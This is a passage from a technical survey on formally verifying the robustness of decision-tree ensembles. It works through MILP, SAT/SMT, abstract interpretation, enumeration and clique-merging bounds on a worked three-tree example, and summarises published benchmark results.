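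For the rejected input (3, 7), keeping x1 below 4 requires no change, moving it into the interval from 4 to 6 requires a change of 1, and moving it to 6 requires a change of 3. The expression 3 − p₄ − 2p₆ gives these values. Moving x2 below 5 requires a change of 2.

| Distance | Cost on x1 | Cost on x2 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 − p₄ | q₅ |
| L1 (sum of the moves) | 3 − p₄ − 2p₆ | 2q₅ |
| L2, squared | 9 − p₄ − 8p₆ | 4q₅ |

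For the first three distances, the program minimises the sum of the two features' terms. The L2 objective stays linear because the squares are computed before the solver starts. For L∞, the program adds a continuous variable b that must be at least as large as each feature's L1 term, and minimises b. To get (3, 7) accepted with the least change, x2 must drop to just below 5. Since x2 = 5 is not low enough, the smallest distance of 2 is a limit that no input attains. Kantchelian and colleagues add a margin of 0.0001 to deal with such cases.

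The program can include other linear objectives and constraints. If ten yes-or-no features record which of ten categories applies, exactly one of them must be 1, so the ten tests "below 0.5" must add up to 9. The MILP encoding of sensitivity puts two copies of the ensemble in one program.

### Branch and bound

Solvers find the optimum by branch and bound. They first solve the linear relaxation. If the variable for some test is fractional, they split the problem into one case where it is 0 and one where it is 1, then solve the relaxation of each. They discard a case if it has no solution or if its bound shows that it can't beat the best input found so far.

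Here is the whole search for the accepted input closest to (3, 7) in L1 distance:

| Case | Result of the relaxation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No test fixed | distance 1, with q₅ = ½ | split on q₅ |
| q₅ = 1 | distance 2, all tests whole | an accepted input at distance 2 |
| q₅ = 0 | distance 1.5, with p₄ = p₆ = ½ | split on p₄ |
| q₅ = 0, p₄ = 1 | no solution | discard |
| q₅ = 0, p₄ = 0 | distance 2, with p₆ = ½ | discard, since it cannot beat 2 |

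The first relaxation gives too small a distance because it moves halfway into the region x2 < 5. It counts half the distance, takes half of Tree 3's +1 leaf and half of its −3 leaf, and reaches a total of exactly 0. Fixing q₅ at 0 or 1 makes this impossible. After solving five linear programs, the solver has proved that the distance is 2.

Branch and bound is an anytime method as well as a complete one, because a solver that stops early still returns valid bounds. After the first three rows, the solver has found an accepted input at distance 2, so the smallest distance is at most 2. Every case still open has a lower bound of at least 1.5, so the smallest distance is also at least 1.5. A verifier who needs only a guarantee of 1.5 can stop there.

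The formulation of the verification problem affects how much branching the solver needs. For the same input under L∞, the relaxation of the minimum-distance program gives a bound of only 0.6, although the radius is 2. If the verifier instead fixes a trial distance of 2 and maximises the score within it, x1 lies between 1 and 5 and x2 between 5 and 9, so p₆ = 1 and q₅ = 0. The remaining constraints force w₂ = p₄ and w₃ = 1 − p₄, and the total is −2 for any p₄. The relaxation therefore proves the full radius without branching, whereas adding up the highest reachable leaves failed at a distance of 1.5.

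### When the relaxation is loose

The relaxation can give a loose bound even for two trees that share the same two tests, p and q. Tree A outputs +1 if the tests agree (both true or both false) and −1 if they differ. Tree B outputs the opposite, so every input scores 0.

The relaxation can set both tests to ½. In Tree A it then puts weight ½ on the leaf where both tests are true and ½ on the leaf where both are false. In Tree B it puts weight ½ on each of the two leaves where the tests differ. Every split constraint holds, and each tree contributes +1. The bound is therefore 2, which is no better than adding up the best leaf of each tree.

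Branching on one test closes the gap for this pair. If p = 1, Tree A outputs 2q − 1 and Tree B outputs 1 − 2q, so the total is 0 for every q, and the same holds if p = 0. With n such pairs, each with its own tests, the first bound is 2n, and fixing a test removes only the 2 contributed by its own pair. To prove that the maximum is 0, branch and bound must therefore fix a test in every pair along every branch, which takes at least 2ⁿ final cases. Twenty pairs, or forty trees with four leaves each, require more than a million. Commercial solvers automatically add further inequalities and might well detect a pattern this regular, but they can't be relied on to detect every pattern that training produces.

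### Telling 2s from 6s

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their program on classifiers that tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. Each image has 28 × 28 grey-scale pixels, which give 784 features between 0 and 1. The training set had 11,876 images and the test set had 1,990. The models included a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4, with an error rate of 0.25%, and a random forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep, with an error rate of 0.20%. For comparison, they also trained two linear classifiers, a model built from maxima of linear classifiers, a small neural network and a support vector machine.

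They then picked 100 test images that every model classified correctly and measured the smallest change that would flip each model's prediction under L0, L1, L2 and L∞. The Gurobi solver found the exact optimum for the two tree ensembles. The ensembles were among the most accurate models but the easiest to fool under all four distances, and changes that were tiny in L1 or L2 distance were enough.

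Gurobi also solved the problem exactly for the linear classifiers and the maximum-based model. For the neural network and the support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues used attacks, which give only upper bounds on robustness, so those two models may be less robust than they looked in the comparison.

They also tried to make the boosted ensemble more robust. At each round of boosting, a fast search altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to worsen the current model's predictions as much as possible, and the next tree was trained on both the altered and original images. Over 1,000 rounds, the model was trained on more than 11 million altered images. It needed trees of depth 6, and its error rate fell slightly, to 0.20%.

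After a day on a six-core machine, branch and bound was still opening new cases for this hardened model. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore started the solver from the altered image that their fast search had found and kept the best answer after an hour. By that measure the hardened model was the most robust of all under L0, but it was much easier to fool than the original ensemble under L1, L2 and L∞. These distances are also upper bounds, so the losses are real but the gain under L0 is less certain. The hardened ensemble has the same number of trees as the original and is two levels deeper. The extra depth does not obviously explain why the solver failed to finish, so the training itself probably made the model harder to verify.

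Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, treat the mixed-integer program as the strongest attack on a model whose parameters the attacker knows, because if the program has no solution, no adversarial input exists within the constraints. They replaced the usual distances with the estimated cost to a spammer of changing each feature, and their best Twitter spam detector cost 10.6 times as much to evade as one trained normally. Solving the program for a single example can take up to an hour, which is too slow for use during training and is one reason to want quicker bounds, such as those from a graph of overlapping leaves.

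### Maximising a forest over its whole input range

Mišić uses almost the same encoding to choose the input with the highest predicted value, for example a drug compound or a set of shop prices. For a verifier, the same calculation gives the highest score the model can produce. Mišić solved this problem on a laptop, with no time limit, for random forests of up to 500 trees trained on four datasets. With 500 trees, the solver needed 2.7 seconds on data about the permeability of chemical compounds, 178 seconds on solubility, 14 minutes on concrete strength and 19 minutes on wine quality.

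The relaxation was tight on these forests, with a bound within 0.05% of the true maximum for both chemical datasets and within 4.5% for the other two. A weaker encoding links each leaf separately to each test on its path and omits the one-leaf-per-tree constraint. Setting every test variable to one half then allows every leaf to be half active at once, so a wine-quality tree with about 326 leaves contributes half the sum of all its leaf values. The resulting bound was about 120 times too high, and the solver couldn't close the gap within half an hour on any forest of 50 trees or more.

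Mišić also tried a local search, which can supply only lower bounds, from ten random starting points. It found the best input for every concrete forest but fell 18.6% short on one of the solubility forests. Without the solver's upper bound, nobody could have known which result was good.

Large forests are slow to solve partly because they have many split constraints, and Mišić gives two ways to use fewer. One is to keep only the splits in the top d levels of each tree. Dropping constraints cannot lower the maximum, so the answer is still a valid upper bound, and it tightens as d grows. If the program for the worked ensemble omits the second split of Tree 3, it can take the +2 leaf even when x1 is below 4, and the bound is 3 instead of 2. An input it proposes, such as (3, 7), actually scores −2. Mišić proves that the proposed input's actual score can't fall below the bound by more than the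 spread of leaf values under the cut, summed over the trees. Here that spread is 2 − (−3) = 5, which is exactly the gap between 3 and −2. On 100-tree forests the guarantee was very loose for small d, but the proposed inputs were good, and the program found the best wine-quality input once it kept 15 of up to 26 levels.

The other way is to start with few split constraints, solve, send the proposed input down each tree, and add any constraints the input violates. Only the path the input takes through each tree needs checking. This method cut the time from 847 seconds to 32 on the 500-tree concrete forest, but by only about a third on the wine forest.

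The encoding has since become standard. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025), for example, uses one-leaf-per-tree constraints to embed forests, boosted trees and trees with a linear model in each leaf in larger optimisation problems.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a decision, for instance that a loan would have been granted if the applicant's income had been $10,000 higher. Finding the smallest such change is the same problem as finding a robustness radius, usually with extra rules about which changes make sense, such as that a person's age can't go down.

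Parmentier and Vidal use one binary variable per tree and level instead of one per test. Each variable encodes whether the input goes left or right at that level of that tree, and continuous variables track the input's path. A forest of 100 full trees of depth 5 has 3,100 splits but needs 500 of these binary variables. On census income data, their constraints had 18,330 non-zero coefficients, compared with 163,605 for an earlier MILP that has a binary variable for every leaf and feature level.

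In tests on eight datasets, the method, called OCEAN, found a provably smallest change in 0.5 to 3 seconds on average with 100 trees of depth 5. With 500 trees it took up to two minutes on the hardest dataset, where the earlier MILP and a logic-based method were still running after five hours. A popular heuristic called feature tweaking was no faster than OCEAN and recommended changes that were 1.4 to 31.7 times larger in total than necessary. On two datasets the heuristic failed to find a valid change for some people. Using such a heuristic to measure robustness would overestimate the radius by the same factor.

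The smallest change may also be unrealistic. To prevent this, Parmentier and Vidal add an isolation forest, a set of random trees that flags an input as an outlier if it reaches a leaf after only a few splits. Since this is another tree ensemble, it fits into the program in the same way, with a constraint on the average depth that the input reaches. On a credit-card dataset, the constraint raised the number of plausible explanations from 0 of 20 to all 20, but it also raised the average size of the changes from 0.03 to 0.56 and roughly doubled the solving time. For verification, this means that the nearest input that flips the prediction may be one that nobody would ever submit, and a radius computed without a plausibility rule can be far smaller than the distance to the nearest plausible one. But the rule is learned from data, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who submits an unusual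 input.

MILP is no longer the fastest exact approach to this problem. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) formulated it for a constraint-programming solver, which gives each feature one integer variable for the interval it lies in and removes impossible values as it searches. They compared this method with OCEAN and two logic-based methods on ten datasets, with up to 500 trees, depths of 3 to 8 and a limit of 15 minutes per search. For random forests of 100 trees in which each tree contributes probabilities, the median time was 1.4 to 11.6 seconds with constraint programming and 5.8 to 61.9 seconds with OCEAN. OCEAN spent much of its time building the program, and the two were about equally fast after that. A verifier who checks thousands of inputs against one model could build the program once and reuse it. Both methods return an input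 and a bound if they stop early, and constraint programming found good inputs sooner.

### Tighter formulations

A formulation is ideal if every corner of its relaxation has whole-number values for the variables that need them. Linear solvers can always return a corner, so an ideal formulation needs no branching. Biggs and Perakis (2023), in *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations*, show that the encoding above is not ideal even for a single tree. Suppose a tree tests whether a feature is below 5 and then whether it is below 2. The relaxation can set both test variables to ½ and still give weight ½ to the leaf between 2 and 5, although equal test variables should leave no weight for that interval. They remove this solution by requiring the leaf's variable to be at most the difference between the two test variables. In another version, each constraint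 switches off all the leaves that an ordered set of tests excludes. This makes the formulation ideal for any number of trees that all use the same single feature.

The third formulation brings back the feature's value without big-M constants. It requires x1 to lie between the weighted average of the leaf boxes' lower ends and the weighted average of their upper ends, with the leaf variables as weights. This formulation is ideal for one tree with any number of features, and it uses only two constraints per feature and tree, plus one that makes the leaf variables add up to 1.

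Biggs and Perakis tested it on synthetic forests of 1 to 32 very deep trees, averaging 2,893 leaves, with 1 to 5 features. It was three to four times faster than the older formulations on average. With 32 trees, 32% of its runs failed to finish within half an hour, compared with 76% for Mišić's formulation. On the concrete and wine datasets, with up to 160 trees, Mišić's formulation was sometimes faster when there were more features. Of the versions built on ordered tests, the one with the tightest relaxation was much slower to solve, probably because its constraints involve so many variables, and they left it out of the timing results. It is still useful to a verifier who wants only a quick upper bound from the relaxation.

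Mišić solved ensembles of 500 trees, while the solver often failed on these forests of 32 trees, which suggests that the number of trees is a poor guide to difficulty. The 32 synthetic trees have about 92,000 leaves and nearly as many distinct thresholds, because the data are continuous. The wine forest has more leaves but only 3,981 thresholds.

If a formulation describes each tree separately, its linear relaxation cannot give a tight bound for the pair of trees that always cancel. For Tree A, test values of one half and an output of +1 are the average of the values at two real inputs, one with both tests true and one with both false. For Tree B, the same test values and output are the average of the values at two other real inputs. Both trees can therefore output +1 in the relaxation, and the contradiction appears only when they are considered together.

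Other work looks at the ensemble as a whole and writes its score as a sum of products, since the variable for each leaf is a product of conditions, one per feature. Kim, Richard and Tawarmalani (2025), in *A Reciprocity Between Tree Ensemble Optimization and Multilinear Optimization*, prove that maximising a tree ensemble can be converted into maximising a sum of products, and vice versa, with only a modest increase in problem size. They use this result to derive new formulations, which outperformed existing ones on transport-planning problems in which tree ensembles predicted the costs.

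## Logic solvers, abstract interpretation and enumeration

A mixed-integer program computes the highest score, which the verifier then compares with a limit. Often the verifier only has to determine whether any input's score crosses the limit, and several methods do this directly. Some use a logic solver, and others work through boxes of inputs.

### Writing the question as a formula

A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic constraints such as x1 < 4.

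Take the claim that the worked ensemble accepts every input with x1 of at least 6. The verifier writes down the opposite, that some input in this region scores below 0. With t1, t2 and t3 for the outputs of the trees, the formula has five parts, which must all hold at once:

- Region: 6 ≤ x1 ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 10
- Tree 1: (x1 < 4 and t1 = 3) or (x1 ≥ 4 and t1 = −2)
- Tree 2: (x1 < 6 and t2 = −2) or (x1 ≥ 6 and t2 = 2)
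- Tree 3: (x2 < 5 and t3 = 1) or (x2 ≥ 5 and x1 < 4 and t3 = −3) or (x2 ≥ 5 and x1 ≥ 4 and t3 = 2)
- Bad output: t1 + t2 + t3 < 0

The region forces t1 = −2 and t2 = 2, so t3 would have to be negative, which requires x1 < 4. The formula has no solution, which proves the claim. If the region starts at x1 = 4 instead, the solver can return the input (5, 2), which scores −3.

On larger formulas the solver has to guess and backtrack. Suppose the question is whether any score exceeds 4. The solver might try the +3 leaf of Tree 1 with the +2 leaf of Tree 2, which no input can reach together. It then adds a clause that forbids this pair, which removes three leaf combinations. Two more clauses complete the proof that no score exceeds 4, because the total is at most 2 without the +3 leaf and at most 3 without the +2 leaf. Clause learning is the main strength of logic solvers, since a learned clause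 applies throughout the rest of the search.

If a verifier asks a logic solver whether any input scores above 4, a "no" proves that 4 is an upper bound on the maximum score. A "yes" comes with an input whose score is a lower bound. The verifier can narrow the gap between the bounds by repeating the query with different thresholds. But a query that times out gives no bound, unlike a MILP run that stops early.

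### SMT solvers on boosted trees

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of encoding in its tool, VeriGB. To check robustness, VeriGB first deletes every leaf that the allowed changes cannot reach. It then runs one SMT query per rival class, in parallel, to check whether that class can outscore the predicted one.

They tested it on 200 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 255. Each pixel could change by at most 1, and the solver had ten minutes per image.

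| Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 95.6% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| 50 | 10 | 96.7% | 53% | 38.5% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The solver could prove the least about the most accurate model. The model's high confidence in a classification did not guarantee that the classification would survive small changes to the input. An almost invisible change to one image of a 1 changed its classification from a 1, with 95% confidence, to a 7, with 90% confidence.

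Timeouts were much rarer on other data. On traffic signs, they affected about 1% of images, even for large models. For house-price models, the solver checked whether the predicted price could move by more than $100,000 when six floor-area features each changed by up to 160 square feet. It always finished for models with fewer than 500 trees but timed out on 16% of houses at 500 trees. The other features stayed fixed, which probably left few reachable leaves in each tree.

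Proofs over the whole input range are harder. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) checked a boosted house-price model with seven features and 100 trees of depth 3. The solver took about a second to prove that no predicted price reaches $10 million. The same proof took 11 minutes with 200 trees and 20 hours with 320, and it did not finish in a day with 330. With 100 trees, increasing the depth to 10 raised the time to 76 minutes.

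Two other rules failed, including one that a house with at least 7,000 square feet of living space should cost at least $500,000. Sato and colleagues used the solver to map where the model breaks this rule. Starting from one violation, they widened a box of inputs in each direction while the solver kept finding violations in the added strip, and then searched outside the box. This took 822 solver calls and 18 minutes. A filter in front of the model can send inputs in such boxes to other software, although some of those inputs obey the rule. Sato and colleagues judged the method practical for fewer than about 200 trees with a depth below 5.

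Mišić maximised 500-tree forests over their whole input range within 19 minutes. The models and data were different, but the result suggests that MILP is better at global proofs. A likely reason is that an ensemble's score is a sum of many small terms. A clause that rules out a high total must include many leaves, so it excludes little of the search space. A linear relaxation bounds the whole sum at once.

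A direct comparison supports the same conclusion, but it concerned neural networks. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) looked for randomised attacks that fool a whole group of two or three small networks trained to classify shrunken images. The MILP solver finished 13 of the 14 problems in the main comparison, each in under two and a half minutes. The SMT solver finished four within two hours and did not prove any group robust. On three of those four, however, it found a stronger attack than the MILP solver, which only had to find one above a set strength. Networks need far more arithmetic than trees, so the result may overstate the difference for tree ensembles.

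### Counting votes with a SAT solver

If each tree in a forest votes for a class, the verifier can avoid general arithmetic. The tests become true-or-false variables, as in the MILP encoding, and the ordering constraint becomes the clause "if x1 < 4, then x1 < 6". Other clauses link the tests to each tree's vote, and a counting circuit adds up the votes.

*Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Gisolfi, 2022) presents the Tree Ensemble Accreditor, a tool built at Carnegie Mellon University on an encoding of this kind. The tool checked robustness at 10,500 MNIST test images, a task Gisolfi found intractable for the enumeration tool VoTE, and at more than 100,000 samples from a radiation-screening application. In a clinical application, Gisolfi adjusted the forest's decision threshold to minimise false alarms while provably satisfying a safety rule.

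A counting circuit can also shorten proofs. The previous section described pairs of trees that always cancel, for which branch and bound needs at least 2ⁿ cases with n pairs. If the circuit keeps a running total and the two trees of each pair are adjacent, checking the four settings of a pair's two tests shows that the total returns to 0 after that pair, whatever the results of the other tests. Twenty pairs then need 80 checks instead of more than a million cases. The solver still has to find this short proof, and a different order of trees could make it harder to find.

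Boosted trees are less suited to this approach because their leaf values are fractions, which the circuit must round or store with many digits. Pseudo-Boolean solvers accept weighted sums of true-or-false variables directly, so some sensitivity checkers use them.

### Passing a whole box through the trees

Abstract interpretation comes from program analysis. The analyser runs a program on a simple description of a whole set of inputs and obtains a description that covers every possible output, but may also include outputs that never occur.

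Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, apply abstract interpretation to tree ensembles in a tool called Silva. Given a box of inputs, Silva finds the leaves that the box touches in each tree, then sums the lowest values across trees and, separately, the highest. If the resulting range settles whether the property holds, it stops. Otherwise it splits the box along the leaf boxes of one tree and repeats the calculation on each piece.

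The highest reachable leaves add up to 3, so their sum could not certify the rejected input (3, 7) within a distance of 1.5. Silva would then split the box of inputs within that distance at x1 = 4, along the leaves of Tree 1. The total is 3 − 2 − 3 = −2 on the left and −2 − 2 + 2 = −2 on the right, so the model rejects every input in the box.

Once the region has been cut along every tree, all inputs in a piece reach the same leaf of each tree, so the piece's score is exact. The method is therefore complete as well as sound, provided each test compares one feature with a threshold, because boxes represent such tests exactly. When Silva finds a piece that the model misclassifies throughout, it returns the whole piece, which is a more informative witness than a single input. If time runs out, Silva returns a set of classes that includes every class the model can predict in the region, according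 to *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021).

On MNIST, again with changes of 1 per pixel, Silva averaged 0.44 seconds per image for a random forest of 50 trees of depth 10, and took at most 42 seconds on any image. For a boosted ensemble of 100 trees of depth 10, it checked all 10,000 test images in 147 seconds. But on electric motor readings with 48 features, each allowed to change by 1% of its range, a boosted ensemble of only 30 trees of depth 7 took almost seven hours. The larger changes probably let each box touch more leaves, so there was more to cut.

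Silva handles only perturbations measured by the largest change to any single feature. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) argues that this restriction excludes realistic attackers. It converts the tree and the attacker's options into a small program and analyses that program. This allows more kinds of attack, but the analysis is no longer complete.

### Enumerating every region

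Enumeration lists the possible leaf combinations and checks each one. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, an enumeration tool that works through the trees in order and drops a partial combination as soon as its boxes stop overlapping. In the worked ensemble, the +3 leaf of Tree 1 conflicts with the +2 leaf of Tree 2, so VoTE never combines that pair with Tree 3. It ends with the six cells that inputs can reach.

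This pruning depends on trees sharing features. Twenty-five single-split trees on one feature cut the input space into at most 26 intervals. If each tree tests a different feature, leaves from different trees never conflict, and there are 2²⁵ regions, or about 34 million. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found the method practical for data with few features, with up to 25 trees and depths of up to 20.

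Later versions of VoTE compute a range for each box first and split the box only when the range is inconclusive, much as Silva does. Ranzato and Zanella reported that Silva was up to 6.6 times faster than VoTE, but the two tools had verified separately trained models. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) compares them on identical models with the same time limit. VoTE was usually somewhat faster and used far less memory. On a forest of 75 trees of depth 5, it took 7,860 seconds and 68 MB, against 9,710 seconds and 51 GB for Silva. VoTE finishes one box before starting the next, so its memory use grows only with the number of trees. Wherever both tools solved the same number of images, they agreed on how many were robust, which is evidence that neither has a serious bug.

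VoTE's main advantage is that the property is a separate piece of code, so users can check rules other than robustness. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used it to check ten safety rules for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They trained 45 boosted ensembles, each with 200 trees of depth 10, on examples from existing neural networks, replacing every example that broke a rule. The ensembles still broke a rule in 7 of 175 checks. Most checks took about a second, because the system has only five input variables. VoTE returns only true or false, so unlike Silva, it does not supply an input that breaks the rule.

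### Explanations that force the prediction

The same yes-or-no questions can be used to explain a single prediction. A sufficient explanation is a set of the input's feature values that forces the prediction whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be dropped. The worked ensemble accepts (7, 7), and x1 = 7 is a sufficient explanation because the score is then 1 or 2 for every x2. The explanation for (2, 2) needs both values, because with x1 = 2 the score falls to −2 when x2 reaches 5, and with x2 = 2 it falls to −3 when x1 is between 4 and 6.

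To find an explanation, a verifier fixes every feature and then frees them one at a time. After each step, a solver searches for an input with the opposite prediction. If there is none, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the verifier fixes it again. This takes one solver call per feature, but the resulting explanation may not be the shortest.

Finding the shortest explanation is an optimisation problem that MaxSAT solvers can handle. They satisfy all the compulsory clauses and as many optional ones as possible. Here each optional clause leaves one feature free, and each input that flips the prediction adds a compulsory clause requiring the explanation to fix at least one of the features that differ in that input. The solver proposes the smallest set of fixed features that meets the clauses so far, and the process repeats until no input that keeps those features fixed flips the prediction.

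*Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (2023) gives a method that is twice as fast overall as listing all the minimal explanations. *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (2021) uses MaxSAT for the broader purpose of describing the inputs that belong to each class.

Answer set programming is a third option, in which the user writes logical rules and the solver returns the sets of facts that satisfy them. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) compared it with a SAT-based tool on 20 datasets, using ensembles of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 6 and a limit of 100 seconds per prediction. For random forests, the SAT-based tool always found a sufficient explanation, while answer set programming found one 58% of the time. On the same forests, answer set programming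 always found a contrastive explanation, which is a minimal set of conditions whose change flips the prediction, while the SAT-based tool found one 61% of the time. Answer set solvers write out every instance of every rule before they search, so memory use grows very quickly with the size of the forest.

For boosted trees, both tools used a less demanding method to compute explanations, choosing each tree's worst leaf separately and adding up the values. The guarantee is sound, but the explanations may include unnecessary conditions, because a single input may not be able to reach all those leaves. Even so, answer set programming finished only 21% of these cases, while the SAT-based tool finished all of them.

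An explanation with a guarantee can still be too long to read. Takemura and colleagues also listed majority explanations, which are minimal sets of conditions that force more than half of the trees to keep their vote. In the cases they completed on Titanic passenger data, each prediction had on average about 128,000 such explanations, with a mean length of 213 conditions.

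## Bounds from a graph of overlapping leaves

Enumeration is exact but slow because it checks every conflict between leaves. Adding up each tree's best leaf is fast, but this ignores conflicts and so gives a loose bound. The method of Chen and colleagues checks conflicts only within small groups of trees and enlarges the groups while time allows. It gives a valid upper bound on the score whenever it stops.

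### The graph and its cliques

Each leaf of the ensemble becomes a node of a graph, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap, meaning that some input reaches both. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so every edge runs between different trees. The worked ensemble has seven leaves and 16 pairs of leaves from different trees. Twelve pairs have an edge, and these four do not:

| Leaf | Conflicting leaf | Reason |
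|---|---|---|
| Tree 1, +3 | Tree 2, +2 | x1 < 4 and x1 ≥ 6 |
| Tree 1, +3 | Tree 3, +2 | x1 < 4 and x1 ≥ 4 |
| Tree 1, −2 | Tree 3, −3 | x1 ≥ 4 and x1 < 4 |
| Tree 2, +2 | Tree 3, −3 | x1 ≥ 6 and x1 < 4 |

A clique is a set of nodes in which an edge joins every pair. The leaves that an input reaches, one per tree, all overlap at that input, so they form a clique. The method depends on the converse, that every clique with one leaf per tree has an input that reaches all of its leaves. Shapes that overlap in pairs don't always all share a point. For example, three thin strips laid along the sides of a triangle overlap in pairs at the corners, but no point lies in all three.

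Any number of leaf boxes that overlap in pairs have a point in common, because each box restricts every feature separately. Along one feature, each box allows an interval that includes its lower end l and excludes its upper end r. Let l* be the largest of the lower ends, belonging to box i. Every box starts at or below l* and ends above it, since otherwise it would not overlap box i. The value l* therefore lies in all the intervals, and choosing a value this way for every feature gives an input that lies in every box. The common overlap is also a box, which runs from the largest lower end to the smallest upper end along each feature.

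The possible leaf combinations are therefore exactly the cliques with one leaf per tree, and the highest score is the largest total leaf value of any such clique. The worked ensemble has six such cliques, one for each cell that inputs can reach. The earlier complexity bound for ensembles with few trees or few features comes from counting these cliques.

To study one neighbourhood, the verifier deletes every leaf whose box lies entirely outside it. An L∞ neighbourhood is itself a box, so the same proof applies, and the remaining cliques are exactly the combinations of leaves that inputs in the neighbourhood can reach.

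Other distances need an extra check. Around (7, 7), Tree 2's −2 leaf is 1 away along x1 and Tree 3's +1 leaf is 2 away along x2. The two leaves overlap, and an attacker who can move a total of 2.5 can reach either one, but reaching both takes 3. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the distance from the input to the common box of each clique, which takes time proportional to the number of features. They tested this version under the L1 distance on five ensembles of 20 trees. On four, it left the same share of test inputs uncertified as an exact MILP, and on the fifth it left 8.8% uncertified, compared with the MILP's 8.6%. It ran two to eight times faster than the MILP.

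### Four bounds on one ensemble

The loosest bound comes from joining every pair of leaves from different trees with an edge. Extra edges can only add cliques, so the maximum cannot fall, and the best clique takes the best leaf of each tree. The bound is the sum of these best leaves, which is 7 for the worked ensemble.

A better bound respects the edges between neighbouring trees in some fixed order. For each leaf i with value v_i, the verifier computes

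d_i = v_i + max d_j

where j runs over the leaves of the previous tree that overlap leaf i. In the first tree, d_i is just v_i. The largest d in the last tree is the bound. This is dynamic programming, because each step reuses the totals from the step before.

| Leaf | Best compatible total before it | d |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1, +3 | none | 3 |
| Tree 1, −2 | none | −2 |
| Tree 2, −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tree 2, +2 | −2 | 0 |
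| Tree 3, +1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tree 3, −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Tree 3, +2 | 1 | 3 |

The bound is 3. It comes from a path through Tree 1's +3 leaf and Tree 3's +2 leaf. These leaves conflict, but the calculation never compares Tree 1 with Tree 3. The bound depends on the order of the trees. It is 2, the exact maximum, with Tree 1 in the middle, and 6 with Tree 3 in the middle.

Merging removes conflicts inside a group completely. Trees 1 and 2 have four pairs of leaves, and three of them overlap:

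- +3 and −2, total 1, for x1 below 4
- −2 and −2, total −4, for x1 from 4 to 6
- −2 and +2, total 0, for x1 of at least 6

Each pair becomes a single node with its own box and total, so the two trees act as one tree with three leaves. The best of these leaves plus Tree 3's best leaf gives 1 + 2 = 3.

Merging this new tree with Tree 3 takes nine comparisons and leaves the six possible combinations. The largest total among them is 2, which is the exact maximum. Each comparison involves only two boxes, even though one of them already represents two leaves. In a general graph, the verifier would have to check a new node against every member of the clique it joins.

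### Merging in levels

Real ensembles have too many cliques to list in full, so Chen and colleagues merge trees over L levels. Each merge joins T trees or groups, so after L levels each group holds T^L of the original trees. The verifier then adds up the best total of each group, or runs the dynamic program along the groups. With T = 4 and L = 1, an ensemble of 300 trees becomes 75 groups of four.

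Merging never loosens the bound obtained by adding up each group's best total, because the best pair in a merged group totals at most the sum of the two separate bests. The verifier can therefore stop after any level and use the current bound. If it continues until one group remains, the bound is exact. For 300 trees merged in twos, that would take nine levels.

The ensemble of cancelling trees from the section on mixed-integer programming shows how much the grouping can matter. Branch and bound needs more than a million cases to prove that twenty such pairs sum to 0. If the two trees of each pair are next to each other, one level of merging with T = 2 proves it with 16 comparisons per pair, or 320 in total. If instead all the first trees come before all the second trees, and each pair tests its own features, then after four levels the first group holds 16 trees that never conflict. That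 group has 4¹⁶ nodes, more than 4 billion, and the bound is still 40. The algorithm groups trees by their position in the ensemble. Any other grouping would be equally sound, and putting conflicting trees together would tighten the bound sooner.

### From a score to a radius

The verifier certifies a radius by using these bounds in the binary search over trial distances described earlier. Chen and colleagues use ten steps, which narrow a starting range of 4 to about 0.004. The result is always a distance for which a proof succeeded, so it is a sound lower bound on the true radius.

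The number of levels affects the radius that the method can prove. The model rejects (3, 7), whose true radius is 2. Within a distance of 1.5, Tree 2 has only its −2 leaf left, and the other two trees have two reachable leaves each. Merging Trees 1 and 2 gives a maximum total of 1, and Tree 3 can add 2, so the bound is 3 and the proof fails. Merging all three trees at a second level shows that every reachable combination totals −2, so the proof succeeds. The binary search returns a radius of 1 with one level and 2 with two levels.

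A model with more than two classes usually has a separate group of trees for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. To compare the predicted class with one rival, the verifier combines their two groups and reverses the signs of the predicted class's leaf values. The sum is the rival's lead, so the same algorithm applies, on an ensemble twice the size of one group. The certified radius is the smallest radius found for any rival. A classifier for the ten digits needs nine binary searches of ten steps each.

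### Regions other than a neighbourhood

The proof about overlapping boxes works for any region that is itself a box. A useful box fixes every feature of an input except one, which can take any value. If the prediction provably never changes within that box, the feature is unimportant for that input. In the worked ensemble, x2 is unimportant at (7, 7). Changing several unimportant features together may still change the prediction, since each proof covers changes to only one of them.

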